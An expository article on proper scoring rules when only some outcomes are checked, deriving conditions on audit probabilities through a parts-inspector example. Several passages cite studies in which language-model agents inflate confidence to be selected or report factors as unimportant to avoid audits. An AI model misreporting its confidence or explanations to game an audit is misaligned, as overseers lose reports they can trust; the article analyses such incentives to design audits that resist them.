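# Truthful forecasts when only some outcomes are revealed: the independence assumption behind proper scoring rules

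## Proper scoring rules and the outcomes they need to see

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the eventual outcome into a number, which can serve as a grade or a payment. The best-known scoring rule was published by Brier (1950) in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. By then, the checking of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, partly because people could not agree on how to measure a forecast's quality. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, say that scoring rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest, and let others measure and rank forecasts afterwards.

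Suppose a buyer who imports machine parts pays an inspector to state the probability that each shipment is faulty. The inspector studies the paperwork, the packaging and the supplier's record, forms a belief p, and states a report r. The buyer sees r but never p, so he needs a payment rule that makes it in her interest to report r = p. Let y = 1 for a faulty shipment and y = 0 for a sound one, and let S(r, y) be what the buyer pays her. The computer scientist John McCarthy posed the same problem in a 1956 paper about a hired weatherman. McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik that the first task was to motivate the weatherman to give "his actual subjective probabilities".

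The requirement concerns her expected payment. With belief p, an inspector who reports r expects

S̄(r; p) = p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0).

The rule is *proper* if reporting r = p maximizes the expected payment, whatever p is. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected payment. Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, and the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

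Some plausible payments fail this test. Suppose the buyer pays r when the shipment turns out faulty and 1 − r when it turns out sound, where r is the inspector's reported probability of a fault. An inspector who believes 0.3 then expects 0.3r + 0.7(1 − r) = 0.7 − 0.4r, so she does best by reporting zero. The same is true for any belief below one half, while for any belief above one half she does best by reporting one. Paying one unit whenever the outcome she called more likely occurs is proper but not strictly proper. If she believes 0.3, a truthful report maximizes her expected payment, but so does any other report below one half. The buyer therefore learns only whether her belief is above or below one half.

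### The Brier and log scores

Brier's score uses the squared distance between forecast and outcome. In its reward form, for an event that either happens or does not, it is S(r, y) = 1 − (r − y)². The inspector's expected payment is 1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r², and one line of calculus settles the matter:

dS̄/dr = 2p(1 − r) − 2(1 − p)r = 2(p − r).

The slope is positive when r is below p, zero at r = p and negative above it, so only the truthful report maximizes her expected payment. Rearranging the expected payment gives 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)². Only the last term depends on the report, so a misreport lowers her expected payment by the square of its distance from her belief. For a shipment she thinks is 30% likely to be faulty, the payments are as follows.

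| Report | Paid if faulty | Paid if sound | Expected payment at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.43 |

This curve is nearly flat around its peak. Moving the report from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the expected score by 0.04, but moving it to 0.31 lowers it by only 0.0001. The incentive to be exactly truthful exists but is weak close to the truth, so quite small outside influences can shift the best report.

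The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened: ln r if the shipment is faulty and ln(1 − r) if it is sound. Its expected value has slope p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is again zero only at r = p. The score is never positive, and a forecaster who reports a probability of zero for an event that then occurs scores minus infinity. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, an elementary introduction based on a football prediction tournament, compares this forecaster to a gambler who has bet everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play.

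The two scores differ most for rare events. An inspector who believes 1% and reports 2% loses 0.0001 in expectation under the Brier score and about 0.003 under the log score, about thirty times as much. There are infinitely many other strictly proper rules. MacKay gives one for earthquake forecasters in which the score is 1 − r, plus ln r if an earthquake occurs. Its expected value, 1 − r + p ln r, is also highest at r = p.

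### The curve and its tangents

All of these rules can be pictured by graphing G(p) = S̄(p; p), the reward that a truthful forecaster with belief p expects to receive. For the Brier reward, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), a shallow bowl-shaped curve that equals 1 when she is certain either way and falls to 0.75 when she thinks the odds are even.

With the report fixed at, say, 0.3, the expected payment p · S(0.3, 1) + (1 − p) · S(0.3, 0) is a straight line in the belief p. It falls from 0.91 at p = 0 to 0.51 at p = 1, touching the bowl at p = 0.3 and running below it everywhere else. Choosing a report therefore means choosing a tangent line, whose heights at p = 0 and p = 1 are the two possible payments. An inspector whose belief is 0.6 but who reports 0.3 expects 0.67, while a truthful report would have given her an expected payment of 0.76. Misreporting lowers her expected payment by 0.09, the vertical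 gap between the line and the bowl at p = 0.6.

The curve has to bend upwards for a reason that Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, put in general form. Truth is optimal when G(p) equals the best that any report could earn at belief p. G is then the upper edge of a family of straight lines, and such an edge is always convex. The converse holds as well. Start from any convex G, write G′ for its slope, and pay

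S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r).

The resulting rule is proper, and strictly proper if G has no straight stretches. Gneiting and Raftery proved that, apart from some technical conditions on infinite payments, every proper rule for a yes-or-no event has this form. McCarthy had stated a version of the result in 1956, and the statistician Leonard Savage developed it in 1971. McCarthy wrote to Shubik that a colleague had found an error in the 1956 paper that affected only the case of two possible outcomes, and that he had lost interest before understanding the problem. Gneiting and Raftery's theorem covers that case.

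The more sharply G curves, the greater the expected loss from a misreport. For small deviations, this loss is about half the second derivative of G times the squared deviation, as MacKay explains. For the Brier score, the second derivative is 2 everywhere, so an error of a given size produces the same expected loss at every belief. For the log score, it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches zero or one.

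### What can be added to a score

If the buyer adds a fixed fee c to every payment, the inspector's expected payment rises by c whatever she reports. The curve and all its tangents move up together, and her best report doesn't change. The fee can also depend on the outcome, with the buyer paying more for faulty shipments than for sound ones. This adds p · c₁ + (1 − p) · c₀ to her expected payment, which depends on p but not on r, so the curve and its tangents tilt together and each tangent still touches the curve at the same value of p. Multiplying the whole score by a positive number also leaves her best report unchanged.

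The literature often uses this freedom. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, writes the log score with a free constant for each outcome. The loss form of the Brier score, −(r − y)², is the reward form minus 1. Sign conventions also differ. Gneiting and Raftery treat a higher score as better, while most of the more recent literature, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), treats a lower one as better. When every outcome is revealed, none of these choices affects what a forecaster should report. The added constant does matter when the report changes the chance that the forecast will be checked.

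Adding to the score or rescaling it preserves the guarantee of truthful forecasts, but few other changes do. A bonus for passing a threshold or a prize for first place breaks the guarantee because it is not a straight-line function of the score. MacKay describes how a prize for first place led him to misreport in his department's first tournament, even though the scoring rule was proper. Leading with a few games to go, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, so that his nearest rival could not overtake him. The guarantee also requires that the forecaster care about her expected payment and not about its spread, an assumption that holds throughout the inspector case.

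### When nobody sees the outcome

Every formula so far depends on the outcome y, so a buyer who leaves a shipment sealed cannot calculate 1 − (r − y)². Most buyers leave most shipments sealed, because opening them takes time and damages goods. The same problem arises wherever the outcome is expensive to learn or is revealed only under certain conditions. A doctor may put the chance of a tumour at 5% and therefore never order the biopsy. A forecasting site annuls a question when its wording turns out to be ambiguous. A firm asks its staff how a product would sell and then decides not to launch it. Boutilier distinguishes his model from earlier ones on this point. In his running example, a mayor asks for the probability of rain before choosing between the park and a banquet hall, and it rains or stays dry whichever she picks. In the models of Othman and Sandholm and of Chen and Kash, each decision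 has its own uncertain result, which is revealed only if somebody takes that decision.

Some notation makes the gap explicit. Let z = 1 if the buyer learns the outcome and z = 0 if he does not. The revelation probability π is the chance that z = 1. Let d be the default payment, the amount the inspector gets for a shipment that stays sealed. What she receives is then

z · S(r, y) + (1 − z) · d.

Paying nothing is still a default payment of zero, and its effect depends on the form of the scoring rule. Brier rewards lie between 0 and 1, so under the reward form an inspector who gets nothing for a sealed shipment does as badly as if she had been certain and wrong. Under the loss form, every payment is zero or negative, so getting nothing is as good as a perfect score.

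Truthful reporting can remain the best strategy even when some outcomes go unseen. Suppose the buyer opens one shipment in five, chosen at random, and the inspector scores zero for the rest. At a belief of 0.3, the truthful report now earns the inspector 0.158 on average, and a report of 0.5 earns 0.150. The truthful report still scores higher, but its advantage has fallen from 0.04 to 0.008. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) gives the corresponding result for language models that report how much each factor weighed in an answer. A Brier-type score stays strictly proper as long as every factor has some chance of being checked and that chance does not depend on the report.

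Few buyers choose which shipments to open at random, however. A buyer would more naturally open the ones the inspector called suspicious, and then π depends on the report r. Or the buyer might open nothing and wait for complaints. Customers return faulty parts but not sound ones, so π depends on the outcome y. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026), which studies mechanisms that verify only some of the agents who make a claim, proves that applying a proper scoring rule to only some of those agents is not truthful. The question is then what the chance of seeing an outcome can depend on if reports are to remain truthful.

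### McCarthy's condition

An early paper, McCarthy (1956), stated a different assumption about influence: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is the party that pays. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote it in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. They say most work on scoring rules takes for granted that a forecast does not affect what it predicts, and cite McCarthy as someone who stated this explicitly.

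A forecast can influence an event without influencing whether anyone observes it, and vice versa. Boeken and his co-authors give an example of the first case. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 infections exceeds one half, and that an outbreak always occurs without distancing and never occurs with it. A forecast above one half then prevents the outbreak and any other forecast allows it, so no forecast can be correct. McCarthy's condition fails completely, but the forecaster still receives a score because the health authorities count infections either way.

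The inspector is in the opposite position. The parts were sound or cracked before she wrote her report, and neither the report nor opening the crate changes them, so McCarthy's condition holds exactly. But after a report of 0.02, the buyer may never open the crate, and would then lack the only evidence that could be used to score her.

This second kind of influence probably went unmentioned because of McCarthy's example, in which a weatherman's pay depends on his probabilities and on the weather that occurred, which everyone in town can see. The standard definition keeps this feature. Gneiting and Raftery define the reward for a forecast P when an event x "materializes", and have no separate symbol for an event that occurs but is not observed.

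*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of language-model agents that state their confidence in their own contributions to a platform, which then verifies only a sample. The paper represents the audit as a random indicator alongside the report and the outcome, like z alongside r and y in the inspector example. For truthful reporting to remain the best policy, the platform must set each audit probability above zero before any report arrives, using only public information. After the reports arrive, it must draw the audits with fresh randomness, independently of both report and outcome, and include the contributions it did not select.

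## What must be independent of what

Applied to a forecaster, the safeguards that Zhou and colleagues attach to their audits become three conditions on her chance of being checked. The inspector's probability that the buyer opens a shipment, if she reports r and the shipment's true state is y, is π(r, y). It reflects everything she knows when she reports.

- *Report-independence:* π(r, y) is the same whichever r she reports.
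- *Outcome-independence:* π(r, 1) = π(r, 0). Given what she knows, the buyer is no more likely to open a faulty shipment than a sound one.
- *Positivity:* π(r, y) is above zero for every report.

York, Dahleh and Parkes (2021), in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment*, note that the usual analysis of scoring rules assumes that forecasters cannot influence whether the outcome is revealed. This assumption fails in the case they study, where a lender asks community members how likely their neighbours are to repay a loan. The forecasts can influence who gets a loan, and only neighbours who get one can repay it or default.

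### Why the three conditions are enough

Suppose the default payment d is a constant c. An inspector with belief p who reports r then expects

p · [π(r, 1) · S(r, 1) + (1 − π(r, 1)) · c] + (1 − p) · [π(r, 0) · S(r, 0) + (1 − π(r, 0)) · c].

Under outcome-independence, the same probability π(r) appears in both brackets, and the sum reduces to π(r) · S̄(r; p) + (1 − π(r)) · c. Under report-independence, π(r) is a constant π, which leaves

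π · S̄(r; p) + (1 − π) · c.

The report now appears only in S̄(r; p), the expected score under full revelation. Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which report maximizes the expected score, so if S is strictly proper and π is above zero, r = p remains the only best report. If π is zero, every report gets an expected score of c.

The proof holds for any value of c. The buyer can pay nothing for a sealed shipment, or a generous fee, as long as the amount does not change with the report. The proof also allows a small π, but this weakens the incentive to report truthfully. Under the Brier score, a misreport lowers the expected payment by π(r − p)², so an inspector who misreports by 0.1 and faces a 1% chance of a check loses 0.0001 in expectation.

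Outcome-independence is also necessary once the other two conditions hold. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, study forecasts of an event A that earn a score only if another event B occurs. The expected score is the probability of B times the expected score given B, so a proper rule elicits the probability of A given B. If A is a fault and B is the buyer opening the shipment, the inspector does best by reporting the probability of a fault given that the buyer opens it. Unless she is certain either way, this equals p only if the buyer is equally likely to open faulty and sound shipments.

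Report-independence is not necessary in the same sense, because a designer can sometimes fit check rates and payments to each other. In *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019) consider students who give each other's work one of two grades. A student earns a fixed reward if a teaching assistant checks her grade and agrees with it, and nothing otherwise. Since a lazy student would guess the more common grade, the best rule checks the rarer grade more often. In one of their settings, the check rates are about 10% for the common grade and 29% for the rarer one. Honest work remains every student's best strategy, and with three students per assignment the assistant has to grade 18% of assignments, compared with 50% under a fixed check rate. But to set these rates, the designer has to know how common each grade is and how accurate the graders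 are, whereas a buyer who satisfies the three conditions doesn't need to know anything about the inspector's beliefs.

### Public facts and private signals

Suppose the buyer opens every large shipment and no small ones, and the inspector knows the size before she reports. For a large shipment, π is 1 whatever she reports, and her belief p already takes the size into account, so she still has an incentive to report truthfully. For a small shipment, π is 0, so positivity fails and a truthful report is no better for her than many others. Opening one small shipment in a hundred at random would be enough to make the truthful report her best choice.

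The same rule distorts her reports if she does not know the size. Suppose half of all shipments are large, and she expects faults in 40% of large shipments and 20% of small ones. She believes the chance of a fault is 30%, but the buyer will score her only if the shipment is large, so she does best by reporting 40%. The buyer could solve the problem by telling her the size.

A private tip has the same effect. Suppose the carrier tells the buyer that a crate fell off a forklift, so the buyer opens it. The inspector's report didn't affect that choice, so report-independence holds. But crates that fall are more likely to contain broken parts, and the inspector doesn't know which ones fell, so outcome-independence fails. It would hold if the buyer passed on the tip before she reported, because her belief would then take it into account.

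Comparing the fault rates of opened and sealed shipments will not always expose the problem. For example, a shipment of nuts and bolts might be faulty exactly when the nuts and the bolts come from different factories. Factories A and B each make half of the nuts and half of the bolts, and the pairing is random. The inspector knows which factory made the bolts, and the buyer opens a shipment if factory A made the nuts. Half of the opened shipments and half of the sealed ones are faulty. But when the bolts come from factory A, the inspector knows that the shipment is sound if the buyer opens it, so her best report is a fault probability of zero even though she believes the probability is 0.5. Zhou and colleagues guard against such cases by making each audit draw independent of the agent's private information too.

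Sometimes people check a forecast only if the event happens. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that a forecaster who knows people will judge her only after a financial crisis or a catastrophe has an incentive to exaggerate its probability, because nobody will look at her forecast if the event doesn't happen.

### What the forecaster believes about the rule

Keeping the buyer's rule secret does not reliably avoid these problems, because π is the inspector's own probability and her best report depends on what she believes the rule to be. If the buyer draws lots but she suspects that he opens whatever she calls risky, she will adjust her reports to the rule she suspects. If he does open the risky ones but she believes that he draws lots, she will report truthfully. That belief may not last, since she can see which of her past reports led to a check. Drawing the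 lots in front of her would be safer than secrecy.

Forecasters may also know the rule without working out its consequences. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, language models followed the incentives closely when a table showed them the expected payoff of each report, and much less closely when they had only a description of the audit policy.

Under some payment schemes, forecasters don't need to know the rule that determines which outcomes are revealed. In a decision market, traders forecast the result of each available action, and a decision-maker uses their forecasts to choose one. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), traders need not know how the choice depends on their forecasts, as long as they trust that every action has some chance of being chosen, because the payments give them the same expected payoff as separate, strictly proper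 markets. A plain score with a constant default does not preserve those expected payoffs, so this trust is not enough to ensure truthful forecasts.

The probability of each action can come from the reporters' own uncertainty instead of a lottery. York and colleagues have the lender lend by a fixed rule to the borrowers who seem most likely to repay. Community members report simultaneously, so none of them knows what the others will say or who will get a loan. With suitably designed payments, this uncertainty makes truthful reports strictly best, whereas earlier designs required the decision-maker to randomize.

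### Disagreement as a trigger

A buyer with two inspectors might open a shipment only when their reports differ by more than 0.2. Each inspector can then influence whether the shipment is opened by changing her own report, even though neither controls the gap alone. Suppose one inspector believes the probability is 0.5 and expects her colleague to report 0.2. Under the loss form of the Brier score, with nothing paid or charged for a sealed shipment, she expects a loss of 0.25 if she reports 0.5, because the shipment will be opened. If she reports 0.4, the shipment stays sealed and her loss is zero.

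The reward form reverses the incentive. If inspectors get nothing for a shipment that stays sealed, an inspector whose probability is 0.3 and who expects her colleague to report 0.2 would get nothing for reporting truthfully. By reporting 0.41, she triggers a check and has an expected reward of about 0.78.

Outcome-independence is at risk too, because the colleague may know something she does not. The buyer could restore report-independence by leaving each inspector's own report out of the trigger and opening a shipment when two other inspectors disagree. But outcome-independence still fails if the others disagree more often about faulty shipments than about sound ones. Zarkoob and colleagues warn that check rates based on everyone's reports tie the students' interests together and open new ways to manipulate the system. The best rule they found sets each student's rate using only her own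 grade.

### Influence without changing a number

Report-independence has to cover everything the forecaster can do, including actions that don't change her forecast. Suppose a forecasting site annuls ambiguous questions and gives each forecaster a score of 0.75 on them. A persuasive forecaster can wait for the event, then argue that the wording was unclear whenever her score would be below 0.75.

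Suppose her complaints always succeed, and she believes that an event has a 30% chance. If she reports 30%, she earns 0.91 if the event does not happen and 0.75 through annulment if it does, for an average of 0.862. If she reports zero, she earns 1 or 0.75, for an average of 0.925. Annulment protects her from a low score when the event happens, so she should report as if she were certain it will not. Her forecast does not directly affect the wording of the question or the staff who decide, but she controls whether the outcome is revealed by choosing when to complain.

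Letting forecasters pick their questions is less harmful to incentives. If the site scores every question a forecaster enters, she still does best on each one by reporting what she believes. But a truthful forecaster expects a score of 0.9525 on a question where her belief is 5%, and only 0.75 where it is 50%. She can raise her average by picking easy questions, which makes the average a poor measure of her skill.

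### Missing at random

Statisticians working with incomplete data often rely on an assumption that sounds like the three conditions. Rubin introduced it in 1976, and Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) distinguished the versions used since then in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*. Roughly, data are *missing at random* if, given the recorded values, the chance that data are missing does not depend on the missing values. They are *missing completely at random* if that chance does not depend on any of the data, recorded or missing.

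Suppose the buyer's records contain the size of each shipment, the inspector's report and, for opened shipments, the outcome. These data can be missing at random even if the chance of opening depends heavily on the report.

| The buyer learns the outcome when | Report-independence | Outcome-independence | Missing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random draw picks the shipment | Holds | Holds | Holds |
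| The shipment is large (size known to the inspector and on file) | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| A draw that favours high reports picks it | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Two inspectors disagree (both reports on file) | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| The carrier phones (call not on file) | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| A customer returns a faulty part | Holds | Fails | Fails |

Letting the report influence which outcomes are revealed does little harm to measurement. Suppose the inspector reports a 0.8 probability of a fault for 100 shipments and 0.1 for 900, and is right on average in both groups. The buyer opens 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, or 90 shipments from each. He finds 72 faults in the first group and 9 in the second, so 45% of the opened shipments are faulty, compared with 17% of all shipments. But he knows how he chose, so he can divide each count by the share of the group he opened,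 which gives 72/0.9 + 9/0.1 = 170 faults in 1,000 shipments. This works because the opened shipments in each group are a fair sample of that group. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) makes the same distinction, advising that sorting cases by the forecast is unproblematic, while sorting them by the outcome can make an ideal forecast look flawed.

The correction treats the reports as fixed, but the inspector chooses what to report. Suppose the buyer opens 90% of the shipments with reports above one half and 10% of the others, and uses the loss form with a default of zero. An inspector who believes 0.55 can cut her expected loss from about 0.22 to 0.025 by reporting 0.5 instead. The data are still missing at random, and the buyer can still accurately measure how well her reports match the outcomes, but those reports no longer state her beliefs.

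Seaman and colleagues distinguish two versions of the assumption that data are missing at random. Rubin's original definition concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while a stronger version covers every pattern that could have occurred. In an exchange of letters, Heitjan called a dataset with no gaps missing at random. Diggle disagreed, because the chance of recording each value had depended on the value itself. Both were right, Heitjan under Rubin's definition and Diggle under the stronger one. An inspector deciding what to report has to consider checks that may never take place, so Rubin's version is of little use to her. Even the stronger version allows the chance of a check to change with her report.

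The three conditions do not guarantee that data are missing at random, either. Suppose two suppliers send equal numbers of shipments, and the inspector reports a 0.3 probability of a fault for every shipment. 20% of the first supplier's shipments are faulty, and 40% of the second's. The buyer opens 10% of the first supplier's shipments and 90% of the second's, but doesn't record the supplier's name. The inspector knows the name and cannot affect the opening rates, so she still has an incentive to report truthfully. But 38% of the opened shipments are faulty, so her reports look too low even though they are right on average across all shipments.

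*A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restates the assumption in causal terms. If only the outcome can be missing, then apart from special cases the recorded variables must block every path between the outcome and whether it is missing. The crate's fall creates such a path because it damages the parts and also leads to the phone call that makes the buyer open the crate. Recording the call blocks the path, even if the buyer does so long after the forecast. But the information helps the inspector's incentives only if she has it before she reports.

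Both settings require positivity. Mathur and colleagues assume that, whatever the true values, there is some chance of observing all of them. Similarly, if the buyer never opened shipments with low reports, he would have no outcomes from them to reweight.

### Action-neutrality

Della Penna (2026, *Beyond Self-Resolution*) makes a related assumption about paid advice, called *action-neutrality*. A principal reads the advisers' reports, makes a decision, and later scores each adviser against a label, such as a test result, an audit or someone else's judgement. Action-neutrality means that an adviser's report does not change the probability distribution of her label. Faithful reporting is then an equilibrium if the score is strictly proper, each adviser has no stake in the decision, and her truthful report expresses her forecast of the label.

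To compare action-neutrality with the three conditions, we can treat "sealed" as a third label for a shipment, alongside "faulty" and "sound". If the inspector is not certain of the outcome, the label's distribution is the same for every report exactly when report-independence holds. Action-neutrality does not require outcome-independence. If the buyer learns about faults only from customers who return parts, the inspector's report does not affect the label, and a proper score can elicit her honest probability that a part will come back. The buyer would need to know how often customers with faulty parts complain to convert this into the probability of a fault. Action-neutrality does not require positivity either, since it holds trivially when the buyer never opens a shipment and the label is always "sealed".

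Della Penna separates action-neutrality from a weaker property, *conditional influence-freedom*, under which an adviser's report has no direct effect on her label once the decision is fixed. A buyer who opens a shipment whenever its report is above one half satisfies the weaker property, because the report does not affect what is inside. But the report determines whether he opens the shipment, so action-neutrality fails. It also fails whenever a principal follows the advice and sees only the result of the action he took.

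The *forecast-invariance* condition of Boeken and colleagues leaves a similar gap. It requires the outcome to be independent of the forecast, given the action taken. In their Covid-19 example, the forecaster can meet this condition by giving two probabilities of many infections, one with social distancing and one without. They prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can still fail, because the forecasts may influence which action the government takes and therefore which probability can be checked.

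## When the report changes the chance of being checked

A buyer with a limited budget would rather open the shipments that worry him. Zarkoob and colleagues let the chance of a check depend on the grader's report, and kept graders honest by fitting the check rates to the payments. A less careful buyer might keep his scoring rule, pay a fixed amount for every shipment left sealed, and open the suspicious ones more often. The inspector's report then affects both her score and the chance that she receives one.

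### The pull away from the truth

Suppose the buyer opens a shipment with probability π(r), which depends on the report but not on the outcome, and pays a constant c for a sealed shipment. An inspector with belief p expects

π(r) · S̄(r; p) + (1 − π(r)) · c = c + π(r) · (S̄(r; p) − c).

The slope of this payment with respect to the report is

π′(r) · (S̄(r; p) − c) + π(r) · dS̄/dr.

At r = p the second term is zero, because the expected value of a proper score is flat at the truth. The expected score there is G(p), so the slope at the truth is

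π′(p) · (G(p) − c).

The difference G(p) − c is what a truthful inspector expects to gain if the buyer opens the shipment instead of leaving it sealed. If higher reports attract more checks, she does better by reporting slightly more than she believes when this difference is positive, and slightly less when it is negative. The scoring rule does not prevent this, because the penalty for a very small misreport is much smaller than the misreport itself.

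Truth is her best report at every belief between 0 and 1 only if this slope is zero at all of them. A strictly convex G can equal the constant c at no more than two beliefs, so π′ must be zero at all the others. Because π is smooth, it must then be constant. An unmodified, strictly proper score with a constant default therefore gives truthful reports at all beliefs only if the check rate is constant.

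A check rate that jumps is slightly less restricted. By the theorem of Gneiting and Raftery, the whole payment scheme is proper only if a truthful inspector's total expected payment, c + π(p)(G(p) − c), is a convex function of her belief p. A convex function has no jumps between 0 and 1, so π can jump there only at a belief where G(p) = c, which means she does not mind whether the buyer opens the shipment.

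Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, prove a similar result for an agent that always receives a proper score but also gains a benefit that depends on its report, such as permission to act. Truthful reporting remains best for every belief, however much the agent values this benefit, only if all truthful reports bring the same benefit. They credit the core of this result to Boutilier. Unlike the inspector's gain from a check, the benefit of a given report in their model does not depend on the agent's belief.

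### One check rule, two opposite distortions

Suppose the buyer opens each shipment with a probability equal to the reported probability of a fault, so π(r) = r. He pays the reward form of the Brier score for opened shipments and nothing for sealed ones. An inspector who believes 0.5 expects

r · (0.5 + r − r²),

which has slope 0.5 + 2r − 3r². The slope is zero at r = (2 + √10)/6, so her best report is about 0.86. She expects 0.534 from it, compared with 0.375 from the truth.

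The rule distorts reports even more when the inspector's belief is low. If she is certain that a shipment is sound, she would earn nothing by reporting zero, because the buyer would never open it, so her best report is 0.58. At a belief of 0.3 it is 0.72, and at every belief above two-thirds it is 1. If the buyer knew that she was maximizing her expected payment, he could calculate her belief from any report below 1. But if she reported 1, he could infer only that her belief was at least two-thirds.

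Now suppose the buyer uses the loss form, −(r − y)², and changes nothing else. She expects

−r · ((r − p)² + p(1 − p)).

This is zero if she reports zero and, unless she is certain of the outcome, negative for every other report, because being checked can only cost her money. So she reports zero whether she believes the probability is 0.05 or 0.95, and the buyer never opens anything. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* contains a version of this result for language models, in which checking factors in proportion to their reported importance rewards a model for reporting them as unimportant.

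The two forms differ only by a constant, which would not matter if the buyer opened every shipment. But he pays it only when he opens the shipment, so its expected value, π(r) times the constant, depends on the report. Adding the same constant to the payment for sealed shipments would remove this dependence. The expected value of a fee that depends on the outcome also varies with the report, but the buyer can't add the same fee for sealed shipments because he doesn't know which of them are faulty.

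The loss form with a default of 0 is equivalent to the reward form with a default of 1. The table shows how the best report changes with the default for an inspector who believes the probability is 0.5, again with π(r) = r.

| Paid for a sealed shipment (reward form) | Best report at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.50, tied with 0 |
| 1 | 0 |

A default of 0.75 makes the truth a best report for an inspector who believes 0.5, because G(0.5) = 0.75, but not for inspectors with other beliefs. An inspector who believes 0.3, for example, expects 0.79 from a check if she reports honestly. Because this is more than the default, she reports 0.35 to make a check more likely.

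### How far a small slope moves the report

Few buyers would make the check rate rise as steeply as this. For gentler rules, there is a simple approximation. The slope of the expected score is dS̄/dr = G″(r)(p − r), where G″ is the curvature of G. Putting this into the condition for the best report, and evaluating everything else at p, gives

r − p ≈ π′(p) · (G(p) − c) / (π(p) · G″(p)).

The check rule affects the inspector's best report only through π′/π, the proportional increase in the check rate as the report rises. Doubling every check rate therefore doesn't change the best report.

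Suppose the buyer opens half of the shipments reported at 0.5, and the inspection rate rises by one percentage point for every ten points of reported probability: π(r) = 0.5 + 0.1(r − 0.5). He uses the reward form with a default of zero. For an inspector who believes 0.5, the formula predicts a shift of 0.1 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 2) = 0.075. Her exact best report is 0.573, a shift of 0.073.

This misreport raises her chance of a check only from 50% to 50.7%, and her expected payment from 0.375 to 0.378. An inspector who even mildly dislikes lying might report truthfully. But if she lied, the buyer would have trouble noticing. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the number of outcomes needed to detect an inflated report is inversely proportional to the square of the inflation. For a shift of 0.073, the buyer would need roughly a couple of hundred opened shipments.

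Under the Brier score, the distortion is worse for rare events. With the same check rule, an inspector who believes a fault has a 1% chance does best by reporting 11.6%. The Brier penalty for a ten-point error is the same near zero as in the middle of the range, whereas the log score's penalty for small errors around 1% is about fifty times as large as the Brier score's. If the buyer paid the log score plus 1 for opened shipments and nothing for sealed ones, her best report would be about 1.3%.

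The formula is accurate when the predicted shift is small enough that the check rate, its slope, the expected score and the curvature hardly change between the belief and the report. With π(r) = r, it predicts the report poorly. For the reward form and a belief of 0.5, it gives a report of 1.25, which is not a probability. For the loss form and the same belief, it gives 0.25, but the best report is zero. Lovén and Tarkoma derive the corresponding formula for their extra benefit and prove that its error shrinks with the square of the weight on that benefit.

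The formula can predict a small shift even when the best report is far from the truth, because it finds only the best report near the truth. Take the reward form with π(r) = r again, and suppose the buyer pays 0.8 for a sealed shipment. The formula predicts that an inspector who believes 0.5 will report 0.45, and her expected reward does have a local peak at about 0.44. But she expects only 0.776 there, and she can get 0.8 for certain by reporting zero.

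A buyer can reduce the distortion by opening some shipments regardless of the report. Suppose he uses the loss form with a default of zero, and opens shipments with probability 0.25 + 0.5r instead of r. An inspector who believes 0.5 no longer reports zero, because the shipment would still have a one-in-four chance of being opened, which could expose her to a large loss. Her best report is now one-third. She still has a reason to understate the risk as long as the chance of opening rises with her report.

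### Cut-offs

The buyer might use a cut-off instead of a sliding scale, opening every shipment with a report of at least 0.6 and no others. Under the reward form, if sealed shipments score zero, so does any report below 0.6. An inspector whose belief is below 0.6 therefore does best by reporting exactly 0.6, since a higher report would lower her expected score. That expected score is 0.70 if her belief is 0.3, and 0.64 even if she is certain that the shipment is sound. Inspectors with beliefs above 0.6 report truthfully. Every report is then at least 0.6, so the buyer opens every shipment, although the cut-off was meant to save on checks.

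Under the loss form, all the uncertain inspectors instead report something below 0.6, and he opens almost nothing.

The same problem arises when reporting above a threshold brings some other reward. Zhou and colleagues consider a platform that selects agents based on their reported confidence. An agent that needs to raise its report by d to be selected, and values selection at b, gains by doing so whenever b > ηd², where η is the weight on the Brier score. If η is 1 and the agent is 0.05 short, any benefit above 0.0025 is enough. A larger η narrows the range of beliefs at which agents gain by exaggerating, but for any finite η, agents whose beliefs are close enough to the threshold still do. The platform's audits in this model are already independent of the reports, so that independence alone does not solve the problem.

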